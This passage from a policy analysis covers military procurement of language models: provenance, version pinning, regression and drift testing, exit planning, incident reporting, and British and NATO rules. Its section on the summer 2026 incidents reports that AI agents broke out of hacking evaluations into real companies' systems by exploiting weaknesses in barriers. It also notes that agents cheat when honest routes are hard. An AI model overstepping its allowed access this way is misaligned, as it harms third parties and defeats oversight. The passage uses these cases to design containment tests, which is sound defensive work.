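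Section 1513 calls for contractors to protect covered technology but does not require them to give the buyer such a list. Its definition of covered technology would still provide good headings for one, since it names source code, weights, methods and algorithms, training data, and evaluation software.

Vendors of closed models, whose weights are private, are unlikely to fill in the most important lines. They do not usually disclose which documents they trained on, how they filtered those documents, or how much of the text came from other models. They regard these details as trade secrets, and a detailed list would also help copyright plaintiffs and anyone looking for a source to poison. A buyer can instead ask the vendor to sign a statement that no banned company's model contributed weights or training text, name the broad types of data and the collection dates, and let a cleared inspector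 read the full record on the vendor's premises.

Even a candid vendor that has collected billions of web pages can name the collection but cannot identify the 250 pages that someone planted in it. The bill of materials is therefore more useful for the data an integrator adds, which is small enough for people to review, than for the base model's training data.

### Closed and open-weight models

Open-weight models change what the buyer can check and control:

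| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Its answers, and any documents the vendor supplies | Its weights and internal activity too, but seldom its training data |
| Host | On the vendor's cloud, or on a government network if the vendor agrees | On any sufficiently powerful computer, including one with no outside connection |
| Freeze | For as long as the vendor and the contract keep the version available | Indefinitely, by keeping the file |

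The right to inspect a model's weights provides less assurance than it seems to. Researchers can sometimes connect a pattern of internal activity with bad behavior, as they did for emergent misalignment, but no inspection can certify that a model has no hidden trigger. The rights to host the model locally and freeze its version are more dependable advantages. A ship that loses its satellite link can keep using a model on its own computers, and a tester can be sure that the version approved in March is still running in September.

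Open weights also create security risks. An adversary can download the same weights, try millions of hostile inputs in private and use whatever works on the fielded system. The vendor of a closed model sees attacks on many customers and can block a new attack for all of them, while a force that hosts its own model has to find and fix the weakness itself. Open weights also raise more questions about origin, because anyone can modify and republish them, and several popular model families come from Chinese companies.

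The difference between open-weight and closed models narrows when a vendor installs a closed model on a government network. Anthropic said in a sworn statement that it could not alter or shut down Claude on classified systems, which would make the model close to frozen, though the Pentagon still could not read its weights. For a narrow task on a disconnected network, an open-weight model from a known developer will often be the better purchase if it meets the error limit. For work that only the strongest models can do, the buyer may have to accept a closed model and negotiate for local hosting and a guaranteed period of access to each version.

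### The summer 2026 incidents

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems, but it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI disclosed five days later that the models were its own, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to test their hacking ability. The agent carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. OpenAI said the models exploited a chain of weaknesses in both companies' systems while looking for the solution to the test, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*.

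The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found three incidents, the earliest from April. Claude's task was to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, and it compromised real systems, Fortune (2026) reported. Fortune blames a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests, while Anthropic calls it a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had noticed the incidents before the review began on 23 July, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*.

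The two cases point to different failures. OpenAI's models got past barriers the company had put up. Nothing blocked Claude from reaching the internet, and its only indication that it should stay inside was a false statement.

There are good reasons not to use these incidents to predict how ordinary military software will behave. The companies had told the models to hack, and Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic says its models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. OpenAI says in its technical report that its production guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

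These points are reassuring about a chatbot that drafts award citations, but much less so about a model used by a military cyber unit. Like the testers, the unit would tell the model to hack, and it might well want the model's safeguards reduced. Some military uses are therefore closer to the tests than to civilian office work.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If each run carried that risk independently, an office that tried an agent 3,000 times would have an 88 percent chance of seeing no such run. But the runs were not independent, since four of the six belonged to one incident. The risk depended heavily on the agent's environment, so a buyer should test the containment directly rather than wait for an agent to escape by chance.

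| What went wrong | What the buyer should see first |
|---|---|
| The test network was online when everyone believed it was sealed | Someone independent of the vendor tries to reach outside systems from within, before the first run and after every change of configuration |
| Models found a way through the barriers | A red team attacks the barriers using the strongest model available, with safeguards reduced as far as the planned use would allow |
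| Nobody noticed Claude's intrusions for about three months | Testers leave a harmless way out and measure how long staff take to spot an agent using it and stop it |
| Hugging Face could not tell whose model had broken in | Each agent has its own login, and logs kept outside its reach record the model version behind every action |

The red team should include tasks that have no honest solution, because agents cheat more when the legitimate route is difficult. It should also test whether an agent can gain unauthorized access to other systems on its own network. A classified network with no internet connection would have prevented Claude's intrusions, but it does not stop an agent from moving out of a logistics database and into the personnel files on the same network. The agent should have only the permissions its task needs, enforced by software it cannot change.

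How much of this a buyer needs depends on what the agent can do. A summarizer with no tools or connections can do little harm beyond writing a bad summary, so checking its permissions is probably enough. An agent that can run code or send messages should pass all four demonstrations on the buyer's own network. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration and AI companies were developing secret safety measures. There may be good reasons to hide the details from attackers, but a program office with the right clearances can still insist on watching the measures work.

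## Updates, monitoring and replacement after purchase

An agent that stays within its permissions in March may exceed them in September if the vendor has replaced the model in between. A buyer therefore needs control over when the version changes, the right to keep measuring the system in use, and a practical way to leave the vendor. It should settle all three before awarding the contract, while competing vendors still have a reason to agree.

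### Keeping one version and testing the next

Version pinning means keeping one version of a model in service until the buyer agrees to change it. Vendors commonly offer a model under a general name, which refers to the newest release, and a dated name, which refers to a single release. If the contract gives only the general name, the vendor decides when to update the model. The contract also has to fix the standing instructions, filters, search software and settings such as temperature, because changing any of them can alter the answers even when the weights stay the same.

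Vendors can't run every old version forever, since each one takes up computing capacity. A reasonable contract might require the vendor to give 60 days' notice of a change and keep the old version running for 90 days afterwards so the buyer can return to it. Urgent security fixes need an exception. The vendor could install such a fix at once, tell the buyer the same day and reverse it if the buyer's tests show damage.

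Regression testing means running the old tests on the new version to check whether anything got worse. Suppose the brigade's office runs both versions of its summarizer on the same 1,500 patrol reports. The old version misses an enemy contact in three reports and the new one in ten, including one report where both miss it. The new version therefore fails on nine reports that the old one handled and succeeds on two that the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of those 11 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of nine or more going against the new version would be about 3 percent. The office has good reason to keep the old version.

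Two versions can also make the same number of errors but different kinds. If each version misses three contacts, the old one because of slang and the new one because of grid references, analysts who have learned to double-check slang will be checking for the wrong errors. The office should read every new failure, even when the overall score has improved.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a change in performance over time, and it can happen even to a pinned model because the work can change. For example, a newly attached unit may use different abbreviations, or the enemy may switch from trucks to motorcycles. The office can usually tell a change in the work from a change in the system by rerunning the system on old scored reports every month and comparing the results with checks on current reports.

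| Old scored reports | Current reports | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Worse | The work has changed |
| Worse | Worse | The model, its filters or the surrounding software has changed |
| Worse | Steady | The system has changed in a way that current work doesn't yet expose |

Someone has to read the current reports in full. Suppose an analyst checks 20 of the brigade's 200 daily reports, chosen at random. At ten minutes each, this takes over three hours a day and gives the office 560 checked summaries after four weeks. If the true miss rate is at the limit of one in 500, the office will find four or more misses only about 3 percent of the time. If the rate has risen to one in 100, it will find four or more about 81 percent of the time. Four misses in four weeks would therefore be a sensible alarm threshold, though a fivefold increase in the miss rate could still go undetected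 for a month or longer.

CDAO is to judge AI projects mainly by usage and mission impact. Usage figures are a poor way to detect drift, because people keep using a tool when they can't see what it omits. Mission impact would be more helpful if CDAO counted errors as part of it.

### What 30 days allows

In his January Department of War memorandum, Hegseth told CDAO to agree with vendors on a delivery schedule that lets the Pentagon deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. This requires the ability to deploy a new model quickly, and does not order anyone to delete the previous version or move every use to the new one at once. But Hegseth also wrote that the Department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", so an office that kept one version for a year would be going against his evident aim.

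The White House has since pushed in the same direction with its June memorandum on AI in national security, which gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October (120 days) to revise their procurement processes for "the rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". Basumallik and colleagues point out that it is unclear how this review fits with the procurement guidelines that Congress ordered from a CDAO-led team on a much longer schedule. Congress also created an AI Futures Steering Committee, but gave it no dedicated staff or budget. The committee must report by 31 January 2027 on how the Pentagon should evaluate and adopt more advanced systems.

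For the brigade's summarizer, an office that has prepared its test set could do a good deal in 30 days:

| Test | Possible in 30 days? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test on 1,500 scored reports | Yes | 250 hours of checking takes three analysts about 11 working days |
| Replay of known attacks | Yes | Software can run most of them |
| Trial with ordinary analysts | Perhaps | A week may be enough if the unit can spare the people |
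| Proof of a failure rate under one in 10,000 | No | It takes about 30,000 clean trials, or 5,000 hours of checking |
| Effect on users' habits | No | Analysts may take months to start trusting a new version too much |
| Resistance to new attacks | No | Attackers only start studying a model once they can use it |

Security authorization may take longer than testing. Courtney said that getting permission to run software on a military network usually takes three to six months. The January memorandum calls for "reciprocity", under which one office accepts another's security authorization. Reciprocity could save more time than skipping a regression test.

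The number of releases is also a problem. If three vendors each released a model every two months, an office that tested them all would spend 4,500 hours a year, the work of more than two full-time analysts. It would do better to skip most releases and test one when the vendor says it will fix a fault that matters to the unit.

An office that stays on an old version, however, forgoes improvements in accuracy and gives attackers longer to study the model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters that the lead among AI companies changes "every month", and that troops would be worse off with a model that had fallen behind.

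The brigade handles about 12,000 reports over 60 days. If the old version misses a contact in one report in 500, it will miss about 24 in that time. A better version that misses one in 1,000 would miss about 12, but one that has deteriorated to one in 100 would miss about 120. If those are the only two possibilities, switching without a test and leaving the new version in place for 60 days would lead to fewer expected misses than keeping the old one only if the chance of deterioration is below one in nine. An office that uses the tool to draft letters could accept a much higher chance, because a bad version would do little harm.

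Buyers can often get most of the benefit of both policies. CDAO could offer the new model for drafting within 30 days while the targeting staff keep the pinned one. The brigade could run the new version in the background on each day's reports, with only testers seeing its output. In 30 days that would produce 6,000 summaries of real reports without putting a patrol at risk. Running both versions would roughly double the summarizer's computing costs, and the test would not show how analysts react to the new version.

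### When to test again

Lugo and Davis studied the Pentagon's software rules and found that the guidance on managing AI after fielding had no defined triggers for retraining or new approval. Official documents already contain the basis for several such triggers.

| Trigger | Who has argued for it | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model or its filters | The Department of Energy, whose contract clause requires advance notice of changes that could affect accuracy or neutrality | The regression test |
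| Measured performance falls | The Pentagon's test office, whose 2024 manual requires a process for detecting and responding to such changes | The old scored reports, then tests aimed at the cause |
| A year has passed | The Department of Energy, which requires vendors to reverify compliance annually | The regression test, with some new cases |
| The system moves to a riskier use | Congress, which told the Pentagon to match assessment to the risk of the use | The operational test, under a new statement of purpose |
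| A serious incident occurs | Senators Jim Banks and Gillibrand would require vendors to report incidents, and a retest is the natural next step | The tests that should have caught the fault |

The annual trigger is the weakest because it comes due whether or not the system has changed. It is still useful as a backstop for small, unreported changes. A program office could reasonably omit it for a tool that drafts letters.

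### Removing Claude

The Pentagon had to stop using Anthropic's products quickly in 2026, after the two disagreed over limits on the use of Claude. President Trump's order of 27 February allowed six months, until 27 August. On 10 September, Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. By 5 October, when the BBC reported on the change, the Pentagon had said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Palantir's Maven platform.

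The exit therefore took about seven months, even with a presidential order behind it. An ordinary program office should not plan on being faster. Some of that time may have gone to getting other companies' models onto secret networks, since the Pentagon announced most of its agreements to do so only in May, and some to rebuilding software around those models. Michael's account does not separate the two. A buyer can avoid the first delay by keeping a second model authorized, and shorten the second by designing software so that models are easy to swap.

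Surprisingly, Maven was not the last to move. Claude had been deeply embedded in the Palantir work, but Michael said in September that all of it had switched "months ago". One plausible reason is that Palantir's software stood between the users and the model and could connect to several models. An integrator can make a model easier to replace in this way.

The same arrangement makes the integrator harder to replace. The data connections, the users' working methods and many of the records are in Palantir's software, so removing Palantir would be a much larger job than removing Anthropic was. This is lock-in, a dependence that makes leaving too slow or expensive to be practical. Hegseth sensibly addresses this in his memorandum by telling program managers to require interfaces and documentation "sufficient for third-party integration without prime contractor support". Before accepting a system,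 an office can test this by hiring another company to connect a second model using only the documentation.

Portability also depends on whether the replacement does the job as well. According to Michael, Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". This is weak evidence, because Michael had led the negotiations against Anthropic and the users may have been comparing the new tools with an older version of Claude. He gave no error rates, and neither speed nor popularity measures how often a model misses an enemy contact. A regression test on tasks Claude had already done would have been much better evidence, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one.

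A statement that an armed force has stopped using a product is also hard to check, because "stopped" could refer to classified networks, every integrator's software, or the private accounts of staff. Vincent reported that in September at least one official was still paying for Claude at home. An inventory of which systems contain which model would let an inspector confirm that use had stopped on the networks and in the integrators' software, but not in private accounts.

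A planned exit would be less disruptive than an emergency one, so the contract could require the vendor to keep the model running for six months after either side gives notice, and to hand over stored data, instructions and logs in formats that another company can use. The notice period matters most when the model runs in the vendor's own cloud, where the vendor could end the service. By contrast, Anthropic said it could not shut down Claude on classified networks, which gave the Pentagon time.

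A unit that keeps a second model as a spare could switch to it for one day a year and do its normal work. The drill would expose instructions that work with only one model, and staff who have forgotten how to manage without the usual one. Keeping a spare means paying for another contract and round of tests, so it makes sense for a system that supports operations but probably not for one that drafts award citations.

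Clear exit terms would let the Pentagon leave a vendor without having to label it a security risk. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) describes a legal brief warning that the ruling in favor of Anthropic's designation as such a risk will "threaten all defense contractors". A vendor that fears this label has a reason to charge more or avoid defense work.

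### Who should hear about a failure

An incident report records a failure or near miss so that other people can act on it. For example, an analyst might notice that a summary describes a building as "abandoned" when the source said "possibly abandoned". Correcting the page protects one patrol, but also reporting the error could protect every unit that uses the same version of the model.

| Recipient | What it needs | What it can do |
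|---|---|---|
| Program office | The output, the source, the version and the use | Suspend the system or narrow its use |
| Integrator | The same details, through cleared staff | Find the cause and repair it |
| Model vendor | An unclassified example that reproduces the fault | Fix the base model and warn other customers |
| Other offices using the model | A short description of the fault | Check their own systems |
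| Independent testers | Every report, including near misses | Look for patterns and add new test cases |
| Congress | Deaths, serious breaches and the number of lesser incidents | Question officials and change the law |

Analysts may not report mistakes if doing so counts against them. American aviation handles this well by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, rather than to the agency that could suspend their licenses. An armed force could likewise have analysts report near misses to its testers rather than to their commanders, while still investigating anything that caused serious harm.

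The 2026 defense authorization act offers a useful precedent for reports to Congress. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. The notice must be written and unclassified, with any secrets in an annex, and must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver will last. The same format would suit reports of serious AI failures.

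### The October Senate bill

Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, which Vincent described in October. The bill would give the secretary of defense 180 days to issue regulations for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Those companies would have to disclose to the Pentagon their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting.

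| What a company must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights | 72 hours after discovering it |
| Report a material vulnerability or worrying behavior by the model | Seven days after discovering that it is material |
| Certify that its earlier information is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |

Gillibrand said the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Banks focused more on spying and insider threats. Both aims are reasonable, and the bill would give buyers information they now get only if a vendor volunteers it.

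A buyer still needs its own monitoring because the deadlines are less strict than they look. They start only when an incident is discovered. When Claude entered real companies' systems during tests, nobody noticed for about three months, and a 72-hour deadline would not have started until someone did. The seven-day deadline also depends on the company's own judgment of what is material.

The $100 million threshold could matter even more. OpenAI's agreement has a $200 million ceiling, but the commitment on record in March 2026 was about $2 million, so whether such an agreement counts could depend on which figure "worth" refers to. A developer that supplies its model only through an integrator might have no qualifying deal of its own, unless the regulations cover subcontractors. A program office can close both gaps by writing the reporting duty into its contract and requiring the integrator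 to pass it on.

Vendors have some fair objections to duties of this kind. Three days is rarely enough to find out what caused a breach, and a file listing who can reach a company's weights would be a target for spies. A company might also fear that a candid report of "concerning" behavior would later be used to support a supply-chain-risk designation. The regulations could address the first objection by requiring only a brief notice within 72 hours and an analysis a month later. The third is harder to answer, since the Pentagon has already used one vendor's stated doubts against that vendor. Congress could bar officials from basing a designation solely on a report made in good faith.

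### The 2027 defense authorization act

Congress's annual defense authorization act may also change what buyers can demand, but the fiscal 2027 act had no published final text as of the morning of 7 December 2026. The Senate's version dates from 15 June (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). The House passed its own in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). *Thune Eyes 'Megadeal' as Shutdown Looms* (Political Wire, 2026) relays a Politico report that senators might release a text that day and merge it into a year-end package. House Republican leaders preferred to pass a stopgap funding bill first and perhaps take up the defense act the following week.

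The two drafts of the FY2027 NDAA deal with autonomous weapons policy, AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities, according to Basumallik and colleagues. Some of the drafts' general purchasing rules could affect language models as much as the AI provisions do. Both drafts contain a "right to repair", after a different approach failed the year before (Field 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). Both would also make government purpose rights the default, which might make it easier to hand an AI system over to a new integrator.

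The Senate defines these rights more narrowly and doesn't address how they would pass down to commercial suppliers and subcontractors, which model developers often are. Developers could object that wider rights would give a competitor their most valuable technology, and those with a large civilian market can turn the Pentagon down. But a buyer seldom needs a closed model's weights to switch away from it. The integrator's interfaces, the instructions, the logs and the test data matter more, and a right limited to those would do the developer little harm.

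Field considers the House friendlier to industry than the Senate. The House bill would limit which standard contract clauses apply to commercial products, a category that probably includes most general-purpose language models. Vendors would face less paperwork, but program offices would have to negotiate their own terms for version notices, monitoring and exit. The Senate would start a pilot program that assigns experts in commercial buying to selected programs, which would help offices with nobody able to negotiate such terms.

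## What allied armed forces require

A British team can start from one document, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), whereas an American program office has to piece its duties together from test manuals, memoranda and statutes, some of which have yet to take effect. The British directive, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), covers everything from personnel software to weapons and is probably the fullest of its kind that any American ally has published. NATO has broad principles and a certification standard that was late, and France has concentrated on controlling where its models run.

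### How the British directive works

JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. It applies mainly to AI that the ministry develops or buys for a specific defense need, including a language model in a personnel application or software that suggests courses of action to a commander. Office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot are out of scope if "the risk associated with the resulting material is low". The same model can therefore be in scope for one use and out of scope for another. The weakness is that somebody has to judge the risk to decide whether a formal risk assessment is needed.

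Suppose a British headquarters wanted to buy the patrol-report summarizer. Its project team would have to:

1. define the conditions in which the system will work and the performance it must reach, taking account of how well analysts do the job now;
2. identify the people the system could affect, and assess the ethical risks, including harm from wrong output;
3. rate the risk of this use, which determines who approves it;
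4. test the system across the stated conditions, at their edges and on inputs outside them, and analyze hazards and security threats;
5. write down how people control the system and who is accountable for its use;
6. monitor performance after fielding, and retest whenever the AI is updated.

This requirement makes compulsory roughly the same statement of purpose and test stages that a careful American office would choose for itself.

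Each major part of the UK Ministry of Defence, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. By October 2025, 17 organizations had done so, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). These officers make sure that their organization has the right processes, training and routes for raising concerns. They do not test or certify systems, and the people running each project remain responsible for most risks. Each organization's board must also send the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, an annual statement of AI ethical assurance backed by evidence that auditors can check.

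### What a buyer must show

The hardest requirement for a team buying a commercial language model is in JSP 936, under which the provenance of all data used to train and test the AI "must be assured and documented", including its legal and ethical compliance. A team could do this for the 8,000 patrol reports that an integrator used to tune the summarizer, but not for the base model, because vendors don't disclose the documents they trained it on.

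The directive lets a team depart from a requirement it cannot meet, provided the team assesses and manages the extra risk, a process called tailoring. The ministry also describes the whole directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". Without this flexibility, Britain could hardly buy any leading model. But every such purchase will need an exception to the same rule, so granting it will soon become a formality. The ministry would do better to write a separate rule for base models, under which the vendor signs a statement about banned sources and the buyer does more testing to make up for what it can't see.

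*AI and Defence*, by Whittaker, a lawyer at Burges Salmon, describes the paperwork that suppliers now face. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook with templates for model cards and for system cards, which cover the whole system and its setting. System cards are particularly useful for language models because one model may be used in a dozen products with different data and users.

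Other allies require less, or their requirements apply to something other than buying a model. NATO's principle of reliability commits its members to testing and assurance within defined use cases throughout a system's life, but sets no error limits or sample sizes. Japan's defense ministry issued guidelines in 2025 for AI in the research and development of defense equipment. They classify projects by risk and require a legal and policy review and a technical review for the riskier ones. A chatbot subscription probably falls outside these guidelines because it involves no development by the ministry. Canada's guidance sheet on generative AI tells individual staff which tasks they may use it for.

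### Who signs

British approval depends on the rating:

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves the use |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organization itself, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

Even a cheap tool can be referred to a minister, because approval does not depend on cost. Uses of AI to apply force and "novel and contentious" uses get special attention.

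JSP 936 bases the rating on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". For a language model, the rating can depend on that assumption. Suppose the summarizer makes 30 dangerous errors a year. If the team assumes that analysts will catch 29 of them, one remains and the rating may be minor. If an operational test shows that analysts catch only ten, 20 remain and the decision may have to go several levels higher. The team should therefore measure how well the safeguards work before it settles the rating, because an untested assumption about human review can lower both the rating and the rank of the person who signs.

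Suppliers also benefit from a low risk rating. NOVA (2026) is a small supplier's compliance document for its Claude-based tool. The supplier rates the tool "moderate" and limits it to OFFICIAL material, the lowest British classification. This is one of the few public examples of JSP 936 applied to a named language-model product, but it is a self-assessment, so it doesn't show that the ministry approved the tool. The ministry's own team still has to rate each use, since the same tool might be a minor risk when it drafts training plans and a major one when it ranks officers for promotion.

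NATO's principles call for clear human responsibility, but they do not name an official who must approve a system.

### Who answers for changes

If the AI is updated, the British team must test both old and new behavior, including with regression tests. If a new organization takes over a system, its Responsible AI Senior Officer must understand and accept the risk. If users take the system into a new setting, the team must re-examine how people control it. These rules cover most of the retest triggers that American guidance leaves undefined.

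These rules bind the ministry's staff but not its vendors, which are bound only by their contracts. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) finds that the duty to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" has not become a concrete contract term. The ministry's standard conditions on intellectual property were written for patents, designs and technical documents, and don't cover training data or model weights. A project team could therefore be obliged to retest after every update but have no right to know when an update has happened. JSP 936 only recommends that contracts consider access to data, algorithms and models over the system's life. Making this a requirement, with a standard clause on notice of changes, would probably help more than another layer of review.

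This gap will matter more as buying speeds up. Since April 2026, the ministry has had a three-month fast track for buying AI and other software. It previously took an average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million, according to CSIS. A commercial officer with three months to sign has little time to draft new terms and is likely to accept the vendor's.

NATO faces the same question with the Maven Smart System. Palantir "developed, delivered and implemented" NATO's version, according to the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which runs the alliance's largest exercises. It is unclear whether that version ever used Claude, whether its model changed when the Pentagon's did, or who tested any replacement. An alliance headquarters should have the right to know which model it is using and to refuse a substitution caused by an American political dispute.

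### How far the rules bind in practice

*Laying the Groundwork*, which summarizes the first round of annual statements, is the best public evidence of how JSP 936 works in practice. The ministry calls its progress "formative". Every organization identified a need for more qualified people, and organizations also reported a "pressing need" for more consistent contract terms. These admissions are credible because the ministry had no reason to exaggerate its problems. But the summary does not list the number of systems at each risk rating or identify any system that an officer stopped or sent back, so outsiders cannot tell whether the process has ever changed a decision.

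Much everyday use of language models may fall outside the process. Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that a freedom-of-information request showed in November that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. JSP 936 requires clear labels on products made with AI, but this duty may not cover a policy paper drafted with an out-of-scope office tool. If a model turned out to invent figures, the ministry would have trouble finding the papers that relied on it, even if each one were labeled, because it does not track AI use centrally.

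Ministers are meanwhile pressing for speed, much as Hegseth did. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a June letter to all Ministry of Defence staff, the defense secretary and the ministry's other leaders promised to make leading models available "as soon as possible across all classifications". They asked staff to "be bold" and committed to developing the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI. The letter does not mention JSP 936. The omission does not weaken that directive legally, but a junior officer who reads only the letter would not learn that some uses need approval.

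The Ministry of Defence addresses the conflict between speed and testing by testing many products at once. Its November 2025 announcement, *Launching the AI Model Arena*, describes a platform that can assess up to 100 models simultaneously for performance, reliability, robustness and security, using requirements drawn from JSP 936. Advai (2025), which built the platform with the ministry, explains that suppliers connect their models through a common interface and that every model takes the same tests. The arena went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*.

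The arena could suit language models, because identical tests allow a fair comparison and Advai mentions information retrieval among the tasks. However, the ministry presents the arena as a way to choose candidates before fuller tests, and a competition the ministry opened in September concerned drone swarms. CSIS adds that the arena is not permanently established and has no defined way to pass its results to the people who monitor a system in service. An office could fix the second problem cheaply by keeping the arena's test cases and rerunning them after each update.

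JSP 936 is due for review at least every two years, so the next review should fall by November 2026. The ministry does not appear to have published a revision. The directive predates GenAI.mil, the wide use of agents and the dispute over Claude, and a revision could usefully address all three.

### NATO's principles and its purchase of Maven

NATO's members have agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put them into practice (NATO, 2022). In February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard, which NATO expected it to finish by the end of that year (NATO, 2023). The board was still developing one in November 2024, according to the British defense ministry. It is unclear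 whether the board has finished since.

A certificate would be more useful to a small ally than another set of principles, because the ally could require one in a contract. It would have to be specific, because a certificate that a company follows good practice would not show how often its model misses an enemy contact.

NATO bought Maven before any such certificate was publicly available. The NATO Communications and Information Agency's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) dates the purchase to 25 March 2025. DefenseScoop reported that the purchase took six months from outlining the requirement, which NATO called one of its fastest, and that the system's applications include large language models. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reports that the operational headquarters was to start using the system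 within 30 days of the April announcement and that NATO did not disclose the price.

Six months is long enough for a serious test, and NATO may have run one in private. The alliance does not appear to have published any results or the error limits the system had to meet. In August 2025 the Joint Warfare Centre was still training selected staff to bring Maven into its exercises. Those exercises would have suited an operational test, with ordinary staff officers from many countries and planted errors, before the headquarters depended on the system.

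NATO is taking a more cautious approach to buying a new air command-and-control platform. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) hired Anduril, Palantir and Athea to install their products in NATO's own environments. It will evaluate all three against operational requirements and realistic missions, then take final offers and choose one, according to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of air command and control with key contract awards*. This costs more at the start because NATO pays three companies for a job that one will eventually do, but it lets NATO compare the products on its own networks while the vendors are still competing for the contract. A buyer of language models could do the same for less, because connecting a second model is much easier than installing a second air command system.

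### Where civilian law stops

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, regardless of who operates them. If a European defense ministry builds a targeting aid on a civilian model, the Act sets no requirements for the aid's accuracy or for human oversight of it.

A company that sells a general-purpose model on the civilian European market has to follow the EU AI Act's rules for such models, even if an army is among its customers. Those rules include publishing a summary of the training content and, for most models, giving documentation to businesses that build on them. A defense ministry can ask for the same material. It would help a little with the provenance problem, although the summary names broad types of data rather than individual documents.

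The word "exclusively" also makes the exclusion easy to lose. If an army lends its translation system to the police for a criminal investigation, the Act applies to that use. Software that ranks applicants for civilian jobs at a ministry is harder to classify, because the employer is military but the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. A prudent ministry would keep the records that a civilian employer needs, since doing so takes little effort and a court might not accept that hiring an accountant is a defense purpose.

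Australia's government-wide policy on responsible AI also excludes the defense portfolio. Military buyers in either place need their own rules, because the civilian ones don't cover military uses, where errors are most dangerous.

### Can a smaller buyer rely on American testing?

The case for relying on the Pentagon's testing is strong at first sight. A small army may not have the 250 hours of analysts' time that 1,500 clean trials take. The Pentagon also buys many of the same products, and a model that follows a planted instruction in an American test will probably do so in Estonia too.

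Allied forces may find little American test evidence to rely on. The Pentagon can waive most of its own test rules and publishes few of its test results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency manages Maven for the Pentagon, according to Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office*, so an ally that wants Maven's test records may need to ask a US intelligence agency as well as the vendor. The version sold abroad may also differ from the one the Americans tested.

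Even full access would not end the need for local tests. Suppose a Dutch brigade handles reports of which 70 percent are in English and resemble those in an American test, and 30 percent are in Dutch. The Americans ran 3,000 trials without a miss, which supports a miss rate under 0.1 percent for the English reports. The brigade's overall limit is 0.2 percent. If *x* is the miss rate on Dutch reports, the brigade needs

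0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3*x* ≤ 0.2%,

so *x* can be at most about 0.43 percent. Showing that takes roughly 690 clean trials in Dutch, less than half the 1,500 that the brigade would need if it started from nothing. (The two results together carry at least 90 percent confidence, somewhat less than the 95 percent of a single test.) American testing therefore saves the brigade a good deal of work, as long as it receives the results, knows that the version is the same and spends its own time on whatever the Americans left out.

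In January 2026, Britain's defense ministry was asked what it made of the addition of Grok to American military networks, given joint operations. Pollard (2026), a defense minister, replied in *Military Intelligence* that how the Americans manage their technology is "a matter for them" and that JSP 936 governs British systems. The British government does not claim to rely on American tests, but its position leaves a gap. A British officer in a joint headquarters may act on a summary that Grok wrote and an American colleague forwarded. JSP 936 requires British officials to satisfy themselves about foreign AI that Britain is "to make use of", but it is less clear whether this includes a paragraph in a shared briefing. Allies could close the gap by agreeing to label machine-written text and name the model that produced it.

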